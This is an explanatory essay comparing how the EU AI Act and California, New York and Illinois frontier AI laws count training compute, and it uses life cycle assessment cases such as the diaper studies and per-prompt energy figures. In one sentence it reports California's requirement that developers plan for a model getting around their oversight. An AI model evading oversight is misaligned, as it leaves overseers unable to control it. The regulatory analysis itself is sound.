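# Where AI risk regulation should draw system boundaries between training and deployment

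## The stages of an AI model's life and what a system boundary is

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) identify the models that need closer oversight by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain.

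Suppose two firms run copies of the same model, which stays below such a threshold. The first firm uses it to sort customers' letters. The second lets it work for hours on each problem, connects it to a web browser and a command line, and uses hundreds of copies to find security holes in other people's software. The second firm's copies could do far more harm, even though they have the same training history as the first firm's.

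A rule that counts only training treats both firms' copies alike. Whether it should treat them alike is a question about its system boundary, the set of stages and processes that an assessment or rule counts. For about fifty years, environmental analysts have debated where to draw these boundaries in life cycle assessment (LCA), a standardised method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal.

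### From data to later modification

Work on a language model starts with data. Developers gather enormous amounts of text, mostly from public sources, then clean it and select from it. Some of the text may be synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. The next stage is pre-training, a single very large run in which the model learns to predict text. This run adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent run in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

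Post-training is all training after the large run. DeepSeek first built separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It fine-tuned each one by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. After that, it trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

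Developers test a model during and after this work, both to measure its abilities and to provoke dangerous behaviour. Their own staff may already be using it. This use inside the company that built the model is called internal deployment, and it can happen with or without a public release. A company that releases a model can offer it as an online service and keep the weights to itself, or publish the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with V4.

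The developer or its customers then build the model into products. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them. Much of what lies beyond the model is scaffolding, software that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and a plan so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. When people use the product, the model turns their inputs into outputs, a process called inference. The developer can still update the model after release, and other parties, called downstream modifiers, can change it too.

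In practice, the stages don't always follow this order. Developers give a model more training if it tests badly, and they may use a finished model to generate synthetic data for its successor. The European Commission concedes that techniques such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and merging weights make it hard to say where one model stops and another begins. It therefore counts a model's life cycle from the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. Data preparation comes before the life cycle starts, but the computation used to generate some synthetic data still counts towards the training total.

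### Counting operations

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is the total number of operations performed, but people often confuse it with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s.

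Training compute means the operations spent producing a model's weights, though laws differ on which operations belong to the total. Inference compute means the operations spent running the trained model to produce outputs. For language models, two estimates are standard:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The factors 2 and 6 both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each token requires for every active parameter in the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, adding 4 more operations for a total of 6. Researchers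 still use both factors, the 6 in *ScAn-Bench* (2026) and the 2 in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026).

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, and only the active ones count towards the compute estimate. Pre-training on 33 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's version of the formula is written for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and putting in all 1.6 trillion parameters here would inflate the answer about thirty-three times. The estimate is 3 per cent below the 10^25 threshold, but it leaves out post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute as a rule and about 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The lower figure would keep V4-Pro below the threshold and the higher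 one would put it above, and DeepSeek's use of a series of specialist models makes the 1 per cent figure doubtful here. The estimate's margin of error is also larger than the 3 per cent gap, since the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using this method, the Commission estimates about 10^23 FLOP for an image model that took 200,000 processor-hours.

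Running V4-Pro takes about 2 × 49 billion, or 9.8 × 10^10, FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP, a hundred-billionth of the pre-training total. This is a minimum, because the formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. That work is small for short texts but grows with length, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes it as the main bottleneck for extremely long texts.

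Each answer takes little compute, but together they can take more than pre-training did. Processing a token takes six operations per parameter in training and two in use, so use overtakes pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For V4-Pro that is 99 trillion tokens, which a hundred million people using ten thousand tokens a day each would reach in a little over three months. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the cumulative cost of inference at about the level of training costs, and in some cases above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* claims that inference for widely used systems can exceed training by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). V4-Pro would have to process about 10^17 tokens for use to exceed pre-training a thousandfold, so Erdil's claim is safer.

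A large total of inference compute can come from millions of people's short questions or from one long effort on a single problem, and the two have very different implications for risk. Inference scaling, which means improving results by using more inference compute on each task, concerns the second case. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute by the same formula. With a larger "thinking budget", it performed comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks but still did worse on factual knowledge and the more complex agent tasks.

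### Life cycle assessment

LCA grew out of questions about packaging. In 1969 the Midwest Research Institute compared the resources, emissions and waste behind different beverage containers in an unpublished study for the Coca-Cola Company. A follow-up for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1974 and a similar Swiss study set the pattern of tracing a product "from cradle to grave", as Guinée, Heijungs and colleagues recount in *Life Cycle Assessment* (2011). For two decades LCA had no common method. Firms used LCAs to support their marketing, and studies of the same product reached very different results.

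The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began working on the problem in 1994. Its two main standards on the subject are ISO 14040, on principles, and ISO 14044, on requirements. A data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, *Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), still lists the 2006 editions of both, with later amendments, as the published ones.

ISO 14040, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management* (2009), divides a study into four phases and uses hand drying as an example, comparing paper towels with an electric air-dryer. In the first phase, goal and scope, the analyst states what the study is for and what it will cover. This includes choosing a functional unit, the quantified service used to compare the alternatives. Here it might be a thousand pairs of dried hands, because comparing one towel with one dryer would not be informative.

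The second phase, the inventory, lists each process's inputs and outputs and scales them to the functional unit. In illustrative figures from *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment* (Guinée and Heijungs, 2019), producing a kilogram of aluminium takes 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity and releases 200 grams of carbon dioxide, so a hand dryer with three kilograms in its casing accounts for 60 kilowatt-hours and 600 grams. Divided among all the hands the dryer dries over its lifetime, these amounts may be very small.

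Impact assessment, the third phase, converts the long list of substances into a few scores:

score for an impact = sum over all substances of (conversion factor × mass released)

For climate change, Guinée and Heijungs give carbon dioxide a factor of 1 and methane a factor of 25, so 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide and 1 kilogram of methane count as 125 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. In the last phase, interpretation, the analyst checks the scores against the original question and tests how much they depend on the assumptions.

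The inventory needs a system boundary, which ISO's *Environmental management* (2020) defines as a "set of criteria specifying which unit processes are part of a product system". For the towels, the analyst must decide whether to count the forestry, the lorries and the emptying of the washroom bin. The chain has no natural end, because machines make the paper and other machines made those machines. The analyst therefore uses a cut-off rule to leave out processes judged too small to matter. The share of the true total that lies outside the boundary is the truncation error. Some processes also serve several products, as when a sawmill turns one log into planks and into chips that end up as towels. Allocation means dividing the burden of such a process among the products or parties that share it. Dividing by weight gives a different answer from dividing by price, and Guinée and Heijungs count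 the choice of method among the biggest controversies in LCA theory.

The choice of system boundary can reverse a result. Biofuels look better than petrol if the count begins with the growing crop. A 2008 study by Fargione and colleagues, cited by Guinée and Heijungs, also counted the clearing of rainforest, peatland, savanna or grassland to plant the crop, and found that this clearing released 17 to 420 times as much carbon dioxide as the fuel would save in a year.

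### How far the comparison goes

A literature search found no published work that applies LCA reasoning to rules about AI risk. The nearest work measures AI's own environmental burden. *Towards Green AI* (2024) matches the stages of an ordinary product to a model's data sourcing, training, deployment and decommissioning, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) looks at environmental risks across the life cycle of AI systems. People who write about AI risk use the word "lifecycle" loosely. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and found that seven named no stages and only one sorted its assessment steps by stage.

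Caution is warranted because ISO 14040, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, is expressly not for regulatory use. It also distinguishes life cycle assessment (LCA) from risk assessment and warns that LCA results do not predict risks or whether safety margins will be crossed. Its annex still recommends the life cycle approach, rather than the full LCA technique, for the risk analysis of chemicals and industrial plants.

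AI regulation can borrow roughly these concepts from life cycle assessment (LCA). A compute threshold already contains a boundary (training), a cut-off (smaller models) and an allocation (the duties fall mainly on the developer), whether or not legislators thought of it in those terms. LCA practitioners have long dealt with the problems that arise when such choices stay implicit. Guinée and Heijungs describe a "hired gun" effect, in which analysts adjust assumptions to suit an interested party and no simple independent measurement can expose the adjustments. They recommend making every choice explicit and reporting it openly.

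An inventory of a model's computation would be ordinary LCA bookkeeping, because FLOP from pre-training, post-training and use can be added together just as kilograms can. The next phase of LCA doesn't carry over, because nobody has a factor that converts FLOP into an amount of danger the way the factor of 25 converts methane into carbon dioxide equivalent. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk". They would have regulators use it as a first filter to find models worth examining, but generally not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a developer must adopt.

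Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continually, defines it as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period and notes that one system can carry different risks in different settings. Expected harms from separate events can be added together, but the contributions of separate stages mostly can't, because the stages affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success using a strong model without scaffolding, 1 per cent using a weak model with good scaffolding, and 20 per cent using the strong model with the good scaffolding. The first two figures add up to 2 per cent, so the other 18 percentage points come from the combination, and no measurement can settle how many of them to attribute to the company that trained the model. *CENTRY* would limit the risk from each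 component of a system, such as its datasets, hardware and models. Such limits need a convention for dividing joint effects among the components.

LCA also has no adversaries. Leaving a tonne of carbon dioxide out of an inventory doesn't increase emissions, but leaving a stage out of an AI rule may lead people to do more at that stage. Someone who intends harm can choose a model just under the threshold and make up the difference with scaffolding and long running times. Heim and Koessler list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, among the factors relevant to setting a threshold. A regulator can't determine any of these from a model's training record.

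## What current laws count as training compute

A model's training compute total depends on which law the developer follows when counting it. The European Union sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the American states with comparable laws set theirs at 10^26. The laws also count different operations. A developer that uses one model to generate non-public training data for another must include that compute in the European total, while the California and New York statutes don't specify whether it counts. For a model near a threshold, including that compute can determine whether the law applies.

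### The European presumption

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider has to argue otherwise. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many parts of the Act in July 2026 but left this threshold unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

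A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the training compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep track of the compute used throughout the model's life. Notification can therefore be due before the model exists, or long after its release if later training takes the total over the threshold.

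Providers can contest the presumption by arguing either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. For the first argument, they can use benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission advises them to add details such as the tools they expect the model to use. For the second, they can't rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Because capabilities are compared with those of the most advanced models, the capability bar rises as the field advances, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. Providers of models slightly above the threshold should therefore have better arguments each year.

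The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP into the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must conclude, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, not the Act itself, set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models are general-purpose. A model above it that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, will normally qualify, and its provider must then provide documentation and have a copyright policy. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the draft guidelines had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several models in its sample, which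 academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative of what the law should cover.

The eight models in the final sample have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest model is the only one below the 10^23 FLOP threshold, because its developer trained it on less than a tenth as much text as the smallest. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is excluded, and a model below 10^23 FLOP with unusually broad abilities can still be included.

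The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What goes into the European total

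Under a recital in the AI Act's preamble, cumulative training compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular everything that directly updates the weights. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, although neither text lists it as an example.

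If a developer uses a model to generate a hundred synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all hundred counts as training compute, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

Providers can exclude compute used for tests such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. They can also exclude compute used for research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data whose results they discard. The Commission's list doesn't cover failed pre-training runs, but by the same reasoning a failed run shouldn't count if the developer discards the weights, because it contributed only what the staff learned. The compute does count if the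 developer starts the next run from the saved weights, because the guidelines include the training of existing weights that go into a model.

Two of the exclusions could leave out a lot of compute. Providers need not count the training of a parent model that they use in distillation, or of auxiliary models such as the reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training alone used just under 10^25 FLOP, learned from separate specialist models. If those specialists are parent models in the Commission's sense, V4-Pro's total excludes the compute used to train them. But that training contributed to what V4-Pro can do, so the general rule would count it. An LCA practitioner would call the excluded training an upstream process outside the system boundary, and nobody has shown that the resulting truncation error is small.

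The recital also counts compute only up to deployment, whereas the European Commission, in its guidelines, expects providers to keep counting through their later updates. According to the Commission, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, providers count only operations that directly update the weights, so a developer may need two totals for one model.

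All of this is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The July 2025 guidelines appear to be the current version. The Commission could also ask Europe's standards bodies for a technical standard on general-purpose models, but it had not done so by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date.

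### The American state laws

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order didn't specify which operations to count, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

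California adopted both the number and the wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The statute sets no end date, so any training the developer does after release adds to the total.

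The definition mentions neither synthetic data nor inference. A developer could argue that generating training data isn't training, because the legislators listed the stages they meant to count and left this one out. The state's lawyers could answer that "shall include" introduces a minimum, and that computing power used to generate training data is used to train the model. The list also omits distillation and abandoned runs, and the singular phrase "the original training run" suggests that abandoned runs don't count.

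The duties depend partly on revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when deploying it, covering such things as its intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. These large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

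New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to a model above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's counting rule word for word and uses the same $500 million revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

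New York's requirements are stricter in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules under it. From 2028, the office must publish yearly reports recommending changes to the law, which gives New York a chance to settle whether synthetic data counts. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's official statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

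Illinois's law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. It also uses 10^26 and counts the original run and material modifications, and it makes Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit and framework duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. If they are, any uncertainty in their shared wording has effects nationwide. Congress could still displace all three, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House has urged it to override state AI laws.

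California hasn't settled which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the choices the state faces as it puts the law into effect, along with how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. "Trust but verify" is their name for the law's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and public bodies check their claims. They think California needs more capacity to evaluate and assess models for this to work.

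The compute total will be hard to check under SB 53. Transparency reports don't have to include it, and a developer that believes it is below the threshold would see no need to publish one. A European notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

| Rule | Threshold | Operations counted | Applies from | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
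| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | All compute that contributed to capabilities, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. Testing, failed experiments and the training of parent models are out | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Not counted, but user numbers, autonomy and tools can support designation |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Operations that directly update the weights | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Not counted |
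| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Synthetic data is unclear | 1 January 2026 | Not mentioned |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same wording as California | 1 January 2027 | Not mentioned |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Original run and material modifications | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Not counted |
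| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | No detailed rule | October 2023 to January 2025 | Not counted |

### One model under each rule

Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training a model, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data, which it keeps private. There are two plausible totals:

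without synthetic data: 8 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP

with synthetic data: 9.5 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

In the EU, the choice between them makes no difference. Pre-training alone uses eight times the threshold compute, so the Commission would presume systemic risk, and the company should have notified the Commission before the run began.

In California, counting the compute used for the synthetic data moves the model from 5 per cent below the threshold, where the company has no duties under SB 53, to 5 per cent above it. The company must then publish a transparency report and report incidents, and if its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also produce the framework and the risk assessments. The same question will arise in New York from January 2027, and probably in Illinois.

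Five per cent is also much less than the 30 per cent error that the Commission accepts in a compute estimate, and SB 53's definition sets no margin. Even if the definition is read to exclude synthetic data, a little over 5 × 10^24 FLOP of further fine-tuning would put the model over the threshold. That is about 6 per cent of its pre-training compute, well within the 1 to 14 per cent range that Heim and Koessler gave for fine-tuning.

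If every figure is ten times smaller, the European result becomes just as sensitive to what is counted. Pre-training and reinforcement learning then total 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but the compute used to generate private synthetic data raises the total to 1.05 × 10^25. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, a model with the same capabilities would fall below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk.

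Some of the compute used for reinforcement learning is inference. The model first generates attempts at a task, using about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and then trains on them, using about 6. If it trains once on everything it generates, inference makes up 2 of every 8 operations, or a quarter. If it generates eight attempts of equal length and trains on only one, inference makes up 16 of every 22, or 73 per cent. The Commission's treatment of discarded samples suggests that all of this inference counts as training compute in the EU, and California's wording, "computing for" reinforcement learning, most naturally covers it too. Inference for customers doesn't count, even though it uses the same arithmetic on the same chips.

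### How far the laws ignore use

None of these laws' threshold totals include the operations a released model performs to answer users' requests, though the laws may still take use into account in other ways.

In the EU, how widely a model is used can help bring it into the systemic-risk class. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider the number of registered end-users when it decides whether to designate a model. It must also presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Other criteria include the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can access.

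The number of users is a rough guide to total inference compute when many people ask short questions, but a poor one when a single user runs a model at great length. The firm in the earlier example, which lets hundreds of copies of a model search for security holes, counts as one business user however many copies it runs. If it downloaded the weights, it may not be registered with anyone. The criteria on autonomy and tools are more relevant to this danger, but they apply to the model, and here the firm itself supplied the browser, the command line and the instructions. The Commission would also have to notice the problem and choose to act, since designation is discretionary.

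How a model is used matters far more once the law covers it. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from development, release and use throughout the model's life. In California, large developers must plan for the risks of using their own models internally, including the possibility that a model gets around their oversight. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, unless the model made no material contribution. Each law thus has a narrow boundary for selecting models, based mostly on training, and a wider one for the risks that developers must manage.

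The wider boundary doesn't help with a model that the selection rule excludes. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent of European designation. The revenue test loosely reflects use, because popular products earn money, but it applies only to developers that have already met the compute test. If a smaller model causes a serious incident, the law doesn't require a report, and it encourages one only from developers that also have a frontier model. In the bill's findings, California's legislators accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

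## Choosing whether to compare models, systems or uses

The European and American thresholds all apply to a model, so a regulator who uses them compares one set of weights with another. Life cycle assessment (LCA) instead compares products on the service they provide, such as drying a thousand pairs of hands with towels or dryers. A bus burns more fuel than a car but may carry forty people, so UTC's *Functional unit and reference flow*, a teaching page from a French engineering university, compares the two on "moving one person over 10km".

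The functional unit has to state how much of the service people get and to what standard. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Product, Functional Unit and Reference Flows in LCA* (2004) gives the example of lighting 10 square metres at 3,000 lux for 50,000 hours with the colour of daylight.

The reference flow is the amount of product that delivers this service. One lux is one lumen per square metre, so the area needs 30,000 lumens, or three bulbs of 10,000 lumens each. If a bulb lasts 10,000 hours, each of the three needs four replacements:

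reference flow = 3 bulbs at a time × 5 sets = 15 bulbs

An equally bright bulb that lasted 50,000 hours would have a reference flow of three. The analyst compares three of these bulbs with fifteen of the others, including the electricity each set uses, rather than comparing single bulbs.

### The diaper studies

Around 1990, two rival American industries each paid for a study of diapers. Arthur D. Little's *Disposable versus Reusable Diapers* (1990), written for Procter & Gamble, the largest maker of disposables, compared the diapers one child uses in a week. It assumed that parents use 1.9 cloth diapers per change, because many double them up, and that each cloth diaper lasts 90 uses. On these assumptions, cloth diapers used more than three times as much energy as disposables and six times as much water, while disposables produced more than 90 times as much household waste.

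Lehrburger, Mullen and Jones wrote *Diapers* (1991) for the National Association of Diaper Services, whose members launder cloth diapers. They compared the energy that disposable and cloth diapers took per 1,000 changes. Assuming 1.72 cloth diapers per change and 167 uses of each cloth diaper, they found that disposables took 70 per cent more.

The units differ but can be converted. Arthur D. Little assumed 85 cloth diapers a week, or about 45 changes at 1.9 diapers per change.

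| Energy per diaper change (British thermal units) | Disposable | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little, for Procter & Gamble | 520 | 1,760 |
| Lehrburger and colleagues, for the diaper services | 3,460 | 2,030 |

The two studies give nearly the same figures for cloth, but their figures for disposables differ by a factor of more than six, which no assumption about washing can explain. Lehrburger and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the system boundary. They counted polymer production, fuel production and electricity generation, which they say the earlier study left out, as well as the energy content of the oil and gas that become plastic. They excluded the impacts of making detergent, which makes cloth look better.

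The assumptions about use matter less here. Assuming 1.9 diapers per change and 90 uses per diaper raises the 1991 energy figure for cloth to roughly 2,790 units per change, still about a fifth below the figure for disposables.

One assumption about use does reverse the ranking for water. Lehrburger and colleagues assumed that parents flush the toilet for half of all soiled disposables, as the packets advised, though they conceded that few parents did so. Under that assumption, disposables use 1,980 gallons per 1,000 changes, compared with about 1,380 for cloth from a diaper service. Without any flushing, disposables use 1,230 gallons and the diaper service about 1,300.

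Britain's Environment Agency commissioned an independent study of nappies (diapers) because organisations with a stake in the result had carried out or paid for many earlier studies. It compared the environmental impact of keeping an average child in each type of nappy for the first two and a half years. In 2005 it reported no significant difference between disposables, cloth washed at home and cloth from a laundry service.

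*An updated lifecycle assessment study for disposable and reusable nappies* (Aumônier, Collins and Garrett, 2008) kept the same unit of comparison and varied the washing. It also shows how easy it is to miscount changes. The study uses 4.16 changes a day for disposables and 6.1 for cloth, but these figures cover different groups. The 4.16 is an average over all children up to two and a half, including those already out of nappies, while the 6.1 covers only children still wearing them. Averaged over all children, the cloth figure is between 4.3 and 4.7, much closer to the figure for disposables.

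| Nappies for one child over 2.5 years | Greenhouse gases (kg of carbon dioxide equivalent) |
|---|---|
| Disposable | 550 |
| Cloth, average washing at 60°C with some tumble drying | 569 |
| Cloth, used again on a second child | 535 |
| Cloth, always dried on an outdoor line | 478 |
| Cloth, washed at 90°C | 746 |
| Cloth, always tumble-dried | 815 |
| Cloth, second child, fuller loads and line drying | 342 |
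| Cloth, washed at 90°C and always tumble-dried | 993 |

Using cloth nappies on a second child is enough alone to make their burden lower than that of disposables. Cloth's burden ranges from 38 per cent below that of disposables in the best households to 81 per cent above it in the worst. The manufacturer determines most of a disposable nappy's burden before anyone buys it, whereas a cloth nappy's burden depends mostly on what the buyer does with it.

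*Life Cycle Assessment of Disposable and Reusable Nappies in the UK 2023* (Holdway and Dowling, 2023), a study for the environment ministry, Defra, shows the same contrast. It put disposables at 457 kilograms and reusables at 345, partly because British electricity had become much cleaner. If it had counted only production and distribution, the figures would have been 295 and 36, and reusables would have had about an eighth of the burden of disposables instead of three-quarters. A boundary that leaves out use favours products that do their damage in use, and a rule that counts only training likewise favours AI systems whose risks arise in deployment.

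Even with a well-chosen unit of comparison, people still have to decide which burdens matter most. Reusable nappies did better on climate but worse in 11 of the study's 18 impact categories. In June 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that no type of nappy was clearly better or worse and that the government planned no further action (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

### Energy per prompt

AI companies have begun to publish such figures about their own products. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. It also reports 0.10 watt-hours for the same product, using a narrower method that resembles those of earlier studies.

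| Included in the energy per prompt | Narrow (0.10 Wh) | Comprehensive (0.24 Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.10, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.14, across all data centres |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | No | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle for spikes and breakdowns | No | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | No | 0.02 |
| Training, data storage, outside networks and users' devices | No | No |

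The narrow method leaves out three kinds of equipment, which lowers the estimate by 0.10 watt-hours, and samples only the best data centres, which lowers it by another 0.04.

Elsworth and colleagues name "one serving AI computer" as their functional unit, which is odd, because a computer delivers nothing until someone uses it. They divide the energy by prompts, which are closer to a service, though one prompt may ask for a synonym and another for a long report. To find the median, they calculate the average energy per prompt for each model behind the assistant, rank the models by that average, and take the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. They prefer this to a mean because a few prompts with very high token counts use a disproportionate amount of energy. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but it leaves out the long, energy-intensive runs that a regulator worried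 about misuse would most want to see.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers training as well as use. It gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a reply of fixed length, 400 tokens. For Mistral Large 2, it reports a total of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including the manufacture of servers, which equals about 18 billion such replies. Mistral describes this total both as the footprint of training and as the impact "after 18 months of usage". The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the breakdown combines training and inference into one share, 85.5 per cent of the greenhouse gases, so outsiders can't separate them. Mistral calls the ratio of inference to the whole life cycle key to understanding a model's impact, but would make disclosing that ratio optional.

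Google's carbon figure is 0.03 grams per prompt, less than a thirtieth of Mistral's figure per reply, but the comparison means little. Google lowers its figure to account for the clean energy it buys. Using the average emissions of the grids where its data centres stand would raise the figure to about 0.09 grams, and the two companies would still be measuring different services.

### What a risk rule should compare

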